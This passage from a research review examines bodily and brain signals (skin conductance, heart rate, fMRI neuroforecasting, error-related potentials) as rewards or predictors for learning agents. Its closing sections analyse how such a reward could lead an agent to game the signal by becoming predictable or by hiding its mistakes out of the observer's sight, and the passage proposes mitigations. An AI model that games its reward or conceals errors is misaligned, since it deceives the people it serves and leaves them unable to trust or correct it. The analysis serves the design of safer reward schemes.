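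Reaching the target also doesn't show which emotion caused the arousal. When people compared the two sessions, 19 found the agent's spider more stressful, but 17 also found it more exciting and 16 more fascinating. Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues acknowledge that amusement and anxiety can both raise skin conductance. In therapy, an agent that reached the target by amusing the patient would receive the full reward without serving its purpose.

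People with arachnophobia may react more strongly, but they may also look away from the spider. The experiment did not include such people or measure any effect on fear of spiders, so it tested control of arousal, not treatment of the phobia.

### Heart rate as the goal

Interpreting the signal is much less of a problem when the goal is itself a state of the body. In *PulseRide*, Zahid, Scott and colleagues (2025) built a wheelchair with motors that help the user push. They wanted the motors to keep the user's heart rate within a personal range for moderate exercise. Heart rate is a reasonable measure of physical effort, and the system does not need a measure of the user's enjoyment.

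Ten people without disabilities first pushed the chair at different intensities for 135 seconds to set their personal ranges for heart rate and speed. The agent then trained live for 20 minutes, deciding every 2 seconds whether to turn the motors on. It made 600 decisions, far more than the spider agent. Its inputs included recent heart rate, speed, a summary of the heart's electrical signal and its last action, which gave it some information about effects that had not yet fully appeared.

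On smooth slate, people spent 85.6 per cent of the time in their moderate heart-rate range with the agent's help, compared with 72 per cent when they pushed the chair unaided. On carpet, where the agent had not trained, the figures were 73.2 and 42.8 per cent. Results varied between people, and three spent only 34, 45 and 53 per cent of the time in the range. The chair could not brake, so it could not compensate for users who pushed too hard.

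The reward also included the chair's speed, which participants were trying to keep within a displayed range. A motor that simply held a steady speed might have produced much of the benefit. Zahid and colleagues compared their system only with an unaided chair, so it is uncertain how much heart rate contributed to the result.

Most other closed-loop systems respond to bodily signals without learning. Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues describe a virtual beach that switched between calm and stormy weather according to heart rate variability, and a tropical island where fires and water changed with heart rate. The designers of these systems chose the rules in advance, so the systems don't have to learn which change in the scene caused which bodily response.

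### Movement, heat and habituation

Participants in the spider experiment had to keep still, because pressure on an electrode or a small shift in its position can look like a skin conductance response. The palm has many sweat glands, but a sensor there gets in the way when people need their hands, as Gamboa, Varandas and colleagues point out in *Electrodermal Activity Analysis at Different Body Locations* (2025). Wristbands leave the hands free but usually give a poorer signal.

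Software can remove many artefacts, but a cleaner recording doesn't necessarily make a better reward. Chai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact removal improves electrodermal waveforms but not downstream classification*, trained a network on recordings that experts had corrected by hand. The network reduced the error in contaminated stretches by 17.8 per cent. They then applied it to recordings from 11 people whose balance was disturbed in virtual reality, and tested whether five classifiers could distinguish the seconds before a disturbance from the seconds after it. Removing the artefacts did not improve the classification.

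Cleaning changed balanced accuracy by between −1.35 and +0.93 percentage points, depending on the classifier, and no classifier clearly improved. About 93 per cent of predictions stayed the same, 3.5 per cent became correct and 3.7 per cent became wrong. One reason is that the network added small bumps that resembled real responses. On the expert-corrected data, skin conductance responses were detected less accurately after cleaning in all 43 recordings. An agent penalised for each detected response would therefore have received less accurate penalties from the cleaned signal.

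Artefacts affected only an estimated 4.6 per cent of samples in the balance recordings, so there was little to gain from cleaning them. Cleaning may help more in tasks with heavier movement. When Chai and colleagues deliberately added artefacts and repaired them using their known positions, the most sensitive classifier regained 3.3 points.

Their data also show how cleaning the signal can seem more necessary than it is. Across all recordings, classifiers were 11.3 points more accurate on stretches with few apparent artefacts than on stretches with many, but within each person the difference was only 0.1 points. The noisy stretches came mainly from a few people whose responses were hard to classify for other reasons.

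Heat is a different problem because it causes real sweating. *Wearable Sensing for Personal Thermal Comfort in the Built Environment* reports that skin conductance often rises before people notice that they are too warm. In a room that is slowly heating up, an agent rewarded for low arousal would receive less and less reward for the same behaviour. Subtracting the slow changes in conductance would help, but it would also remove the level that the spider agent used as its reward. Conductance also cannot rise further once the sweat ducts are full, as *The potential of Virtual Reality as anxiety management tool* explains, so a new shock may not change the signal.

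Repetition also weakens the response. *Evaluation of sympathetic skin response for early diagnosis and follow-up* tested children's nerves with electrical stimuli, leaving 40 to 60 seconds between stimuli and making them progressively stronger to counter this habituation. At that pace, an agent would get only 60 to 90 judgements an hour. With faster repetition, the penalty for a mistake could fade while the agent kept making it. If each response is 10 per cent smaller than the last, 35 per cent of the original penalty remains after ten repetitions.

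An agent rewarded for keeping arousal at a target level would raise the intensity as the person habituated. That suits exposure therapy, where patients are supposed to face more as their fear fades. In a game or film, it would keep escalating whether or not the player or viewer was enjoying it.

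## Forecasting choices and market outcomes from brain activity

Neuroforecasting uses the brain activity of a small group, usually about 30 people, to predict what a much larger population will buy, watch or fund. It grew out of experiments that predicted people's own choices. Both compare brain activity with what people later do, which most robot experiments don't.

Most studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), because it can record from the deep structures involved in reward. The scanner takes an image about every 2 seconds. The blood-oxygen response usually peaks 4 to 6 seconds after an event, so researchers allow for this delay when matching the images to what the person saw. They then average the signal within spheres of brain tissue, typically 8 millimetres across.

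They usually place the spheres in three regions. The nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, becomes more active when people expect a gain. The anterior insula, an area of cortex folded beneath the side of the brain, becomes more active when they expect a loss or pain, or are aroused or uncertain. The medial prefrontal cortex appears to weigh these reactions against considerations such as price, risk and delay. It includes part of the area that Donoso most wants to record for training language models.

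### Predicting a person's own purchases

Knutson, Rick and colleagues (2007), in *Neural Predictors of Purchases*, studied 26 people as they shopped inside a scanner with $20 to spend per session. Participants saw each product for 4 seconds, then its price for another 4, and then chose whether to buy it. One randomly selected choice per session was binding. Prices were 75 per cent below retail, and participants bought about 30 per cent of the 80 products.

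Accumbens activity was higher before purchases from the time the product appeared. Once the price appeared, medial prefrontal activity was also higher before purchases, and activity in the right insula was lower. Together, the three signals predicted 60 per cent of choices correctly, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

People's own ratings fitted their purchases far better than brain activity did. After the scan, they rated how much they wanted each product and what they would pay for it. Pseudo-R², a measure of model fit, was 0.105 for brain activity, 0.528 for the ratings and 0.533 for both together, so the scans added only a little information to the ratings. The comparison somewhat favours the ratings, because people gave them after choosing and may have adjusted them to match their choices.

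### From a small group to a market

Market forecasts are more surprising, because brain activity sometimes predicts market outcomes when the same people's choices and ratings do not. In 2012 Berns and Moore scanned people as they listened to new songs. *The prediction of market-level food choices by the neural valuation signal* (2023) reports that activity in the listeners' ventral striatum and ventromedial prefrontal cortex correlated with the songs' popularity over the next three years. However, Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017), in *When Brain Beats Behavior*, point out that early studies like this one did not compare participants' choices with the market's.

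Falk, Berkman and Lieberman (2012), in *From Neural Responses to Population Behavior*, tested three television campaigns for a telephone line that helps smokers quit. The participants were 31 heavy smokers with a strong desire to quit, according to the University of Oregon's *A few individual brains may predict the behaviors of larger populations*. Before the campaigns aired, they watched the advertisements and rated their effectiveness. Ranking the campaigns by medial prefrontal activity gave the opposite order to ranking them by these ratings. The Association for Psychological Science's *Small "Neural Focus Groups" Predict Anti-Smoking Ad Campaign Success* reports that calls to the line then rose to between 2.8 and 32 times their level in a control month, and that ranking the campaigns by this increase gave the order the brain activity had suggested.

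Genevsky and colleagues showed 30 people 36 appeals for documentary films on Kickstarter, a website where the public can fund projects. Participants saw a picture and a short description of each film, then decided whether to contribute from their own payment. Weeks later, 18 of the films had reached their funding goal. In a second experiment with 32 people and another 36 appeals, 14 films reached their goal.

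In *Brain activity forecasts video engagement in an internet attention market*, Tong, Acikalin and colleagues (2020) scanned people as they watched 32 YouTube clips, which they could skip after the first 4 to 8 seconds. The researchers compared brain activity in the first 4 seconds with each clip's views per day on YouTube and with how much of the clip YouTube viewers typically watched.

Two groups tried to forecast stock prices from brain activity. Stallen, Borg and Knutson (2021), in *Brain Activity Foreshadows Stock Price Dynamics*, had people, mostly students, bet on price charts that advanced one day at a time. Van Brussel, Boksem and colleagues (2023), in *Brain activity of professional investors signals future stock performance*, asked professional investors, who averaged 19 years in finance, whether each company's stock would beat its sector over the next year. Both groups used past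 prices and hid the companies' names.

| Outcome | People scanned | Items | Forecast from brain activity | Forecast from participants' choices or ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to a quit line, Falk and colleagues | 31 | 3 campaigns | Correct order | Reverse order |
| Film funding, Genevsky and colleagues | 30 and 32 | 36 and 36 films | 59% and 61% correct | 53% and 56% correct |
| Views per day, Tong and colleagues | 40 before exclusions | 32 clips | 28% of variance | No reliable forecast |
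| Share of clip watched, Tong and colleagues | 40 before exclusions | 32 clips | 16% of variance | 35% of variance |
| Next-day price, Stallen and colleagues | 34 and 39 | 14 and 14 stocks | 66% and 58% correct, using the previous day's price change as well | No reliable forecast |
| One-year performance, van Brussel and colleagues | 34 | 44 stocks | 68% correct | 43% correct |

The 43 per cent comes from a statistical model trained on the investors' predictions. The investors themselves were right 53 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing.

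For individual choices, however, people's ratings are better predictors than brain activity. In the first film experiment, a model using ratings correctly classified 86 per cent of participants' funding decisions, while one using brain activity was right on 58 per cent.

### Shared reactions and individual ones

A hypothesis often called partial scaling tries to explain why brain activity might forecast a market better than it predicts a person. In their 2025 version, Genevsky, Tong and Knutson, in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, write the value of option *o* to person *i* as

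$$U_{io} = V_{ao} + V_{io}$$

where *V*ₐₒ is a part that people share and *V*ᵢₒ is a part specific to the individual. They suggest that the accumbens mainly reflects the shared part, an early emotional reaction. The medial prefrontal cortex and the final choice also reflect individual considerations. Two people might both find a film about a shipwreck exciting, for example, but one declines to fund it because she is saving for a holiday.

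This does not by itself explain why choices fail to forecast markets, because averaging over people removes most of the individual part. If individual considerations are independent and vary *k* times as much as the shared part (in variance), the correlation between the average value in a sample of *n* people and the value in a large market is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + k/n}}$$

With *n* = 30, the correlation is 0.94 for *k* = 4 and 0.87 for *k* = 10. Thirty people's choices should therefore forecast well, unless the sample's individual considerations are skewed in one direction or the laboratory choice differs from the market choice.

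The 2025 analysis tested whether an unrepresentative sample was to blame. It compared existing scans of 32 people from the film research with the choices of 2,956 new people online, and existing scans of 33 people from the video research with the choices of 992 new people online. Genevsky and colleagues divided each online group into quarters by how closely its members matched the scanned group in age, education and other characteristics.

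For films, the scanned group's choices forecast those of the most similar quarter (a standardized coefficient of 0.44) but not reliably those of the least similar (0.28). The coefficients for accumbens activity were about the same for both quarters (0.61 and 0.64). Both results fit the hypothesis. For videos, however, the scanned group's choices failed to forecast even those of the most similar quarter (0.07), so demographic differences cannot explain that failure. The online choices were new evidence, but any chance features of the original scans would also affect these results, so an independent group still needs to repeat the scanning.

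Genevsky and colleagues also report that people's responses to the films were more similar in the accumbens (0.44) than in the medial prefrontal cortex (0.27). Only the accumbens figure was statistically significant, but this does not establish that the two regions differ. Both figures appear to measure the reliability of the group's average response. The statistics reported with the accumbens figure imply an agreement of only about 0.02 between any two individuals.

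Scans of 32 people can therefore give a moderately reliable average, but one person's accumbens response to a film is almost useless for predicting anyone else's, which is a serious limitation for a learning agent with a single observer.

### Few items and flexible analyses

The main limit on these studies is the number of films, clips or stocks they test, which scanning more people does not increase. Falk and colleagues had only three campaigns, which can be ranked in six ways, so a random ranking would be entirely right one time in six. Their outcome measure, the number of calls, also depends on how often each campaign airs. In *The Effectiveness of Online Messages for Promoting Smoking Cessation Resources*, Schmälzle, Cooper and colleagues (2020) instead used the click-through rate of online advertisements, which accounts for how often people see each one.

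With 36 films, the standard error of an accuracy is about 8 percentage points, so 59 per cent is only slightly more than one standard error above chance. In the second film experiment, 22 of the 36 films failed to reach their goal, so always predicting failure would have been 61 per cent accurate, the same as the model based on brain activity. The comparison with 50 per cent is fair only if the researchers balanced the successes and failures, as they did for individual choices.

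Researchers can also make a result look stronger by choosing what to analyse after seeing the data. Genevsky and colleagues avoided one form of this problem by taking the locations of their brain regions from earlier publications. But for the 2017 forecasts, they used activity from the moments when it differed significantly between funded and unfunded films, if there were any. This favours whichever region happens to show a difference. Their 2025 analysis used a fixed 4-second window, which is a better test.

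Van Brussel and colleagues tested activity in three brain regions during each of five information screens, 15 combinations in all. Accumbens activity during three of the screens was related to the stocks' later performance, and the researchers combined the activity from those screens into one score. A second score, for the other two screens, showed no relationship, so they used only the first to calculate the 68 per cent accuracy. They chose that score using all 44 stocks, including those on which they then tested the forecast, so the figure is probably too high.

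The clearest difference in accumbens activity came on the first screen, which showed only the company's sector, industry and size. The investors rated this screen the least important, and company size did not forecast performance. It is hard to see what on it could have indicated how the stock would do a year later.

The two stock studies also differ on which brain region's activity forecasts prices. In Stallen and colleagues' first experiment, accumbens activity was higher before price rises, but this result disappeared in their second, preregistered experiment. In both experiments, insula activity combined with the previous day's price change forecast the next day's price, mainly because insula activity was higher before reversals. Van Brussel and colleagues found a relationship for the accumbens but none for the insula, even when they looked for reversals.

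The tasks were different, so both results could be right. But if a significant result in any of three regions counts as a success, and the regions' signals are independent, pure noise has a 14 per cent chance of producing at least one success at the usual 5 per cent threshold. The 66 per cent accuracy is also partly due to the stocks in the first experiment, whose prices tended to reverse from one day to the next. The forecasting model received the previous day's price change as an input, so it could use this pattern with little help from the brain data.

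In the video study, only accumbens activity had a correlation with YouTube behaviour that held up when the researchers recalculated it using ranks. Its correlation with views per day was 0.46, or 0.54 using ranks. The insula's correlation with the share of a clip that people watched shrank from −0.37 to −0.09 using ranks, which suggests that a few unusual clips produced the original correlation.

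Publication bias would make all these results look stronger. With 32 clips, a correlation must exceed about 0.35 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation is 0.2, only about one study in five will reach that threshold, and every study that does will report a correlation at least 0.15 too high. Reviews of neuroforecasting list successes with songs, advertisements, loans and chocolate, but readers cannot tell from them how many failed studies researchers left unpublished. The accumbens result that failed in the second stock experiment would have looked like another success if the group had stopped after the first.

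### Weak baselines

Predicting market outcomes better than behaviour does is a modest achievement if behaviour predicts them poorly. The choices of nearly 3,000 online volunteers among the films correlated only 0.12 with the real funding outcomes. For videos, the correlation with real viewing was 0.24. Thirty people making similar choices in a scanner could hardly have predicted the outcomes much better. The problem may be that choosing between two films in a survey, or spending money provided by an experimenter, differs too much from funding a project on Kickstarter.

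The video study supports this explanation. The time participants spent watching each clip predicted how long YouTube viewers watched it better than brain activity did. A model that combined behaviour, ratings and brain activity explained 51 per cent of the variance, compared with 35 per cent for viewing time alone. These results therefore best support using brain activity to supplement a behavioural measure that closely matches the outcome being forecast.

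Participants chose clips from their thumbnails, as YouTube users do, but their brain activity during these choices did not forecast the clips' views per day. Activity while they watched the opening seconds did, although YouTube users see those seconds only after deciding to click. Clips with good openings may get more recommendations, but the study cannot confirm this explanation.

Simple features of the items can also be strong predictors. In the first film experiment, 83 per cent of appeals with a face in the picture succeeded, compared with 50 per cent of those with text and 17 per cent of those with a place. Predicting success for faces and failure for places, and guessing for text, would have been right 72 per cent of the time. Nobody knew this rule in advance, and Genevsky and colleagues report that the accumbens result held after they adjusted for picture type. Still, a computer model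 trained on thousands of past appeals would be a cheaper baseline than the choices of 30 people, and harder to beat.

### Forecasts from EEG

Learning agents would be easier to combine with EEG than with a scanner. *The prediction of market-level food choices by the neural valuation signal* lists studies that used EEG to forecast preferences for television content, the popularity of YouTube videos, website purchases and, from trailers, the commercial success of films. These studies cannot test the accumbens hypothesis directly, because EEG picks up activity deep in the brain poorly. In one of them, Dmochowski and colleagues (2014) based their forecasts on how reliably a programme evoked the same response over time.

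EEG also offers many possible measures, so selection is again a concern. *From metric to model* (2026) describes an experiment that compared activity on the two sides of the front of the head with how much people would pay for a product. The researchers examined three frequency bands, and only the fastest, gamma, was significantly related to willingness to pay. Forehead muscles also produce fast signals, so the result needs replication with careful control of facial movement.

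### What people would endorse

A successful forecast of behaviour can still be a poor guide to what people want. This is least of a problem in the quit-line study, because its participants already wanted to stop smoking and would probably have approved of an advertisement that got them to call. Their ratings failed to predict which campaign would work, so using the scans instead corrected a prediction about advertising without going against anyone's wishes.

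Viewing time is more doubtful, since people can keep watching a video and later regret it. Tong and colleagues measured how long people watched, but not whether they were glad they had. Medical Xpress (2020) reports that the researchers hope their work will eventually help people align what they do with what they want to do, which implies that the two can differ.

Purchases raise a similar problem. Knutson and colleagues suggest that credit cards may encourage overspending by dulling the discomfort of paying. An agent rewarded for high accumbens activity and low insula activity could therefore earn more reward by making prices less noticeable. For crowdfunding and small loans, it could do so by choosing more appealing photographs. Genevsky and colleagues note that loan appeals with a happy face can raise accumbens activity and attract more money, but a lender might prefer to choose projects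 on their merits.

*An ALE Meta-Analysis on Investment Decision-Making* (2021) reports that higher activity in the accumbens and ventromedial prefrontal cortex is associated with a tendency among investors to ride market bubbles and lose money. Van Brussel and colleagues found higher accumbens activity for stocks that later did well, but an agent that bought any stock that raised an investor's accumbens activity might also buy into a bubble.

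## Preference or violated expectation

An agent that uses error-related potentials (ErrPs) as reward learns what an observer wants only if ErrPs are reactions to moves the observer dislikes. If they are reactions to unexpected moves, the agent learns to be predictable instead. Most experiments cannot separate the two, because the planted errors are both disliked and unexpected. Kim, for example, describes ErrPs as correlated with people's judgements of an agent's behaviour, but the recordings she used show reactions to unexpected behaviour.

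### Evidence for preference

The response to an event depends on the observer's goal, such as the target of a cursor or the hair colour someone is looking for. ErrPs persist even when errors are common. But in the cursor tasks, everyone agrees which moves are wrong. Iwane, Halvagal and colleagues (2019), in *Inferring subjective preferences on robot trajectories using EEG signals*, tested whether ErrPs also appear when people apply their own standards. Participants judged how a robot avoided an obstacle. ErrPs appeared and reflected subjective aspects of the judgement.

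*Inferring individual evaluation criteria for reaching trajectories with obstacle avoidance* (Iwane, Billard and Millán, 2023) later examined how much of the signal was individual, using recordings from 17 people in the task with the robot arm, the wine glass and the joystick. Shorter paths passed closer to the glass, so people had to weigh efficiency against a comfortable margin, and some accepted paths that others rejected. For each person, the researchers mapped the combinations of path length and margin that the person rejected, and those that the decoder flagged. The two maps correlated at 0.65 on average when they came from the same person and 0.51 when they came from different people.

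The response therefore contains only a little information specific to the person. A model trained on a person's own decoded responses classified paths as acceptable or not with 89.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 88.1 per cent for one trained on someone else's. The signal mostly conveyed the view, shared by everyone, that robots should not pass close to wine glasses.

The personal part of the response may also reflect expectation rather than taste. Batzianoulis and colleagues, who first reported on these recordings, attribute the response to "error expectation", the sense that the robot is about to do something wrong. A cautious person might dislike narrow margins, or might think a collision is more likely than a daring person does.

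Another argument for brain signals is that they may be less distorted by politeness or boredom than ratings, since people can rate something highly to be polite or press any button when bored. An involuntary response would avoid both problems, but only if it reflects preference. This possible advantage is a reason to hope that the response reflects preference, but it isn't evidence that it does.

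### Evidence for expectation

If ErrPs reflect violated expectations, they should shrink when an agent is known to make mistakes. *Learning From the Slips of Others* (de Visser, Beatty and colleagues, 2018) analysed EEG from 19 people who watched four algorithms judge which way an arrow pointed. Two algorithms were right 90 per cent of the time and the other two 60 per cent. The table shows the positive wave about 300 milliseconds after each choice. Surprise is 1 minus the probability of that choice.

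| Algorithm's choice | Surprise | Positive wave |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, usually reliable | 0.9 | 6.29 µV |
| Wrong, often unreliable | 0.6 | 3.61 µV |
| Right, often unreliable | 0.4 | 1.23 µV |
| Right, usually reliable | 0.1 | 0.20 µV |

More surprising choices evoked larger waves. If the waves reflected only how bad the choice was, both kinds of wrong choice would have evoked the same wave. The waves were also larger when people said they trusted the algorithm more.

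The two rows for right choices also count against a signed prediction error. A right choice by an unreliable algorithm is better than expected, so the response to it should look less like an error response than the response to a right choice by a reliable algorithm, but it looked slightly more like one. The difference is only about 1 microvolt, though, and de Visser and colleagues report no separate test of it.

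The response to unreliable algorithms may also be smaller because people pay less attention to an algorithm that is often wrong. An earlier negative wave, at about 220 milliseconds, differed between wrong and right choices, but not reliably between the two kinds of algorithm. Part of the response may therefore persist even when people are used to errors, although this wave was so small that the experiment could have missed a real difference.

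Even the unreliable algorithms were right more often than wrong, so errors were always less likely. *Effects of trait empathy and expectation on the processing of observed actions* (Albrecht and Bellebaum, 2020) made errors the expected outcome in half of its blocks. Thirty-three people watched a fictitious player guess which of two shells hid a ball, which the observers could always see. In those blocks, a trick moved the ball without the player's knowledge, so the observers were surprised by a right guess. The player guessed right half the time in every condition.

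A negative wave at about 160 milliseconds was larger when the observers expected the guess less, but whether the guess was right had no overall effect. *Slip or fallacy?*, a study of pianists, cites this experiment and related work as suggesting that expectation could fully explain the apparent effects of good and bad outcomes when people watch others act.

The results do not support a claim that strong. Albrecht and Bellebaum had predicted the effect in a later wave, at about 335 milliseconds, but did not find it there. When the shells moved fast and the observers could barely predict the guess, the early wave showed, if anything, the opposite pattern and was larger for the outcome they thought slightly more likely. The observers also had no reason to care whether the player won.

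Even when people have something at stake, a welcome surprise can produce a brain response that resembles the response to an error. Escaping a shock did this in an experiment by Talmi and colleagues, but the evidence from such experiments is mixed.

### A clumsy robot and a helpful robot

Suppose two robots each bring someone tea every afternoon. The clumsy robot spills it nine days out of ten. The helpful robot never spills it, and one day in ten it also picks up the glasses the person has dropped. A spill is worth −1 to the person, tea alone 0, and tea with the glasses picked up +1. After a few weeks the person expects an average value of −0.9 from the clumsy robot and +0.1 from the helpful one.

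The table shows the reward each event would give if the brain signal reflected preference, signed prediction error, or surprise. Surprise counts as a penalty because the decoder would classify it as an error.

| Event | Chance | Preference | Signed error | Surprise as penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy robot spills the tea | 90% | −1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Clumsy robot spills nothing | 10% | 0 | +0.9 | −0.9 |
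| Helpful robot brings only tea | 90% | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Helpful robot also brings the glasses | 10% | +1 | +0.9 | −0.9 |
| **Clumsy robot, average** | | −0.9 | 0 | −0.18 |
| **Helpful robot, average** | | +0.1 | 0 | −0.18 |

Only preference ranks the two robots correctly. A signed error averages zero for both because the person has got used to each of them. The clumsy robot could still learn from the signed error to stop spilling, because it gets 1 point more for a careful delivery than for a spill.

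If the signal reflects surprise, both robots learn the wrong behavior. The clumsy robot loses 0.9 for a careful delivery but only 0.1 for a spill, so it learns to spill the tea every day. The helpful robot learns to leave the glasses on the floor.

Real responses probably mix these quantities. The wave that de Visser and colleagues measured shrank by about 40 per cent when the algorithm was less reliable but did not disappear.

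### Brain signals compared with ratings

If brain responses reflect preference, they should help to predict what people say they like. Fiederer, Völker and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Hybrid Brain-Computer-Interfacing for Human-Compliant Robots*. Three people sat next to a robot arm that simulated fetching a cup and handing it to them. Sometimes it stopped out of reach or moved its hand above and behind the person's head. The participants used a thumbstick to rate its behaviour continuously from −1 to 1 while the researchers recorded their EEG, heart activity and breathing.

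The researchers then trained several kinds of model to predict each person's ratings during the last three minutes. The best correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.869 using the position of the robot's hand, but only 0.320 using EEG or the other bodily signals. Even this weaker correlation may not reflect an evaluation, because the slow brain rhythms usually linked to errors were no more useful than faster ones, and the researchers could not rule out signals related to moving the thumb.

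The comparison puts EEG at a disadvantage. The electrodes were dry, the room was electrically noisy, and the arm kept returning to a few programmed poses, which made position a good predictor. A continuous rating also stays low for as long as the hand hovers behind someone's head, while an ErrP follows a change and ends within a second. Even so, the result is a problem for brain-derived rewards, because a robot always has data on its hand's position and, after some rated sessions, could use it to predict approval in similar situations without anyone wearing an EEG cap.

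As a standard, ratings also vary between people and within a session. The person with no experience of robots gave the grasping pose an average rating of 0.00, and the most experienced person gave it 0.84. The inexperienced person's ratings of the good poses also fell during the session.

*Learning User Preferences for Trajectories from Brain Signals* (Kolkhorst, Burgard and Tangermann, 2019) makes a more direct comparison with button presses. Eleven people watched pairs of videos of a robot arm moving around objects on a table. After each pair, they read a statement such as "Path 1 was better than path 2" and pressed a button if they agreed.

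| Source | Better path identified |
|---|---|
| EEG while watching | 63% |
| EEG after the statement | 76% |
| Both EEG recordings | 78% |
| Button | 92% |

The researchers then combined nine comparisons to rank the paths. On a scale from 0 to 1, the top choice scored 0.82 when ranked from EEG and 0.81 when ranked from button presses, which Kolkhorst and colleagues call comparable. However, the EEG ranking gave more weight to comparisons in which the decoder was confident, and button presses have no confidence value. Without this weighting, EEG scored 0.75. A different ranking method, which also used features such as the distance to nearby objects, raised the button score to 0.87, higher than any EEG result.

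The gain from confidence is still interesting because EEG might help measure how much weight to give a button press. Kolkhorst and colleagues suggest that when two paths are about equally good, people who have to press a button choose arbitrarily, while their brain response is weak. They did not test combining EEG with button presses, and a "no difference" button might work as well.

Before each block, participants saw a target path, and they judged paths by how close they were to it rather than by their own taste. They said that the target matched their own preference in 78 per cent of the blocks. The experiment therefore shows that EEG can reveal whether a path fits an assigned goal, but it does not show that EEG can reveal what people like.

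### Crossing liking with expectation

An experiment can separate preference from violated expectation only if it includes unwelcome events that people expect and welcome events that they do not. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a study of software that predicts robot failures, distinguishes rarity, violated expectation and task error, and recommends that future experiments vary the last two independently.

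One of their tests shows why the distinction matters, although it uses camera images instead of brain signals. They scored each image by how much it differed from images of successful runs. Across 20 recorded runs, this novelty score distinguished failures from successes with an AUC of 0.94. They then covered a quarter of each image with a black rectangle. This raised the average novelty score thirteenfold, but the score no longer indicated failure. Its AUC fell to 0.33, worse than chance.

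To run the experiment with brain signals, researchers could first ask each participant to rate a set of robot movements, so that "liked" and "disliked" reflect the participant's opinion instead of the experimenter's. The participant then watches two robots. One makes a liked movement 80 per cent of the time, and the other a disliked movement 80 per cent of the time. Both use the same set of movements, so a decoder cannot succeed by recognising what the participant saw. Researchers would occasionally ask what the robot will do next, as in the shell game, to check that participants have learned what to expect.

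The researchers train the decoder in the usual way, on disliked surprises and liked routine. The other two cells then provide the test.

| | Expected | Unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| **Liked** | Low error probability on either reading | Low if the signal reflects preference, high if it reflects surprise |
| **Disliked** | High if the signal reflects preference, low if it reflects surprise | High error probability on either reading |

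The result could lie in between. Write the decoder's average error probability as

$$p = b_0 + b_D D + b_U U$$

where *D* is 1 for a disliked movement, *U* is 1 for an unexpected one, and both are otherwise 0. An ordinary experiment might find *p* = 0.2 for liked routine and 0.8 for disliked surprises. This shows that the two effects add up to 0.6, but not how large each one is. Suppose the new cells give 0.45 for disliked routine and 0.55 for liked surprises. Dislike then contributes 0.25 and surprise 0.35.

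Preference clearly affects the signal in this example, but the reward 1 − *p* is still higher for the unwelcome routine (0.55) than for the welcome surprise (0.45). For the reward to rank them correctly, dislike must affect the response more than surprise does.

If the decoder failed this test, the researchers could train a new one on all four cells to separate liked from disliked movements. If the new decoder succeeded, that would mean the signal contains information about preference and that ordinary calibration had trained the first decoder to detect something other than preference. The experiment would need many participants, because 200 movements per robot yield only 40 surprises of each kind, and the standard error of one person's detection rate would be about 8 percentage points.

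### What a reaction within a second leaves out

Even a response that perfectly reflected momentary preference would leave out much of what matters. If a robot puts the wrong pills in a weekly box, the observer may see only that it filled the box neatly. The harm comes days later, and people can react to it only once they discover it, long after the robot has received its reward.

The observer may also lack relevant facts. Albrecht and Bellebaum give the example of someone who looks for a spoon in the top drawer when the spoons are usually in the bottom one. If somebody has moved the spoons to the top drawer, that drawer is correct, but an observer who does not know this would probably react to a robot that opened it as if the robot had made a mistake.

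Comparing options also takes time. People in the trajectory experiment could not say which path was better until they had seen both. Decoding from the first two seconds of a video was 53 per cent accurate, barely better than guessing, while decoding from the middle reached 63 per cent. An ErrP after a robot takes a longer route also doesn't show whether the observer would have preferred the shorter one if they had thought about the wine glass.

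A considered judgement is what a person would say after reflection and with the relevant facts. Hasty button presses don't reflect such a judgement either, so the problem is partly timing. Researchers could show people the consequences of an action and record their brain responses then, but someone who has reached a considered judgement can usually just state it.

### Wanting, liking and endorsing

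"Preference" can mean wanting something (feeling drawn to it), liking it (enjoying it when it comes) or endorsing it (approving of it on reflection). Someone who is trying to give up smoking may want a cigarette, hardly enjoy it and regret smoking it. If their robot doesn't fetch one when asked, they may be surprised and annoyed at first but grateful the next day.

The signals in this field relate to different parts of preference. Activity in the nucleus accumbens before a purchase is closest to wanting, and the decoder trained on people's satisfaction with generated images is closest to liking. The error response depends on the person's current goal, which experimenters can assign, so the person need not want, like or endorse that goal.

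None of these signals measures endorsement. Researchers could look for a brain response that predicts what people say a week later, but they would need those answers to train a decoder.

### Rewards for predictability and concealment

If a signal weakens as people get used to an agent, the agent can reduce its penalties without improving. Suppose the observer's expectation *V* starts at 0 and moves a tenth of the way towards each outcome. A robot that breaks a cup every time, worth −1, then receives a penalty of 1 for the first cup, 0.9 for the second, 0.81 for the third and so on. The total is

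$$1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots = 10$$

so the robot never loses more than 10 points, however many cups it breaks. A designer who charged 1 point per cup would have taken 10 points after the tenth and kept going. A robot could also reduce the penalty by beeping before it dropped a cup, since a warning makes the crash less surprising.

Hiding mistakes increases the robot's reward even if the signal reflects preference perfectly. A mistake that the observer doesn't notice gets the same reward on average as a correct action, so when the robot breaks a cup, it gets more reward if this happens silently in the next room. Trial and error will favour the route through the next room, even if the robot doesn't understand deception.

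Ratings can also miss errors that nobody sees, but people can give a low rating because they can't see what the robot is doing, whereas an ErrP requires a visible event. All three people in the study by Fiederer and colleagues gave low ratings when the robot's hand was above and behind their heads, regardless of what it was doing.

### Three ways to limit the damage

Designers can reduce these risks by using the brain signal only for shaping, as in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*. If the task reward penalises broken cups wherever they break, the robot no longer gains by hiding them. However, only potential-based shaping keeps the brain signal from changing which policy is best, and with this form of shaping the robot cannot learn anything that the task reward omits.

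Combining the signal with occasional ratings can correct how the software interprets it. If the ratings show that a person likes some of the moves that evoke ErrPs, the software could learn to stop penalising those moves. This requires enough ratings to cover the robot's different situations. The comparison with hand position suggests that the brain signal may not improve the result once that many ratings are available, so the designer should check whether it does.

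The most promising option is for the robot to ask the person a question when it detects an ErrP. Suppose a person dislikes 10 out of 100 moves, and the decoder has a miss rate of 30 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent. It flags 7 of the disliked moves and 18 of the others, so the robot asks 25 questions instead of 100. The person's answers let the robot identify false alarms and welcome surprises, neither of which it should learn to avoid.

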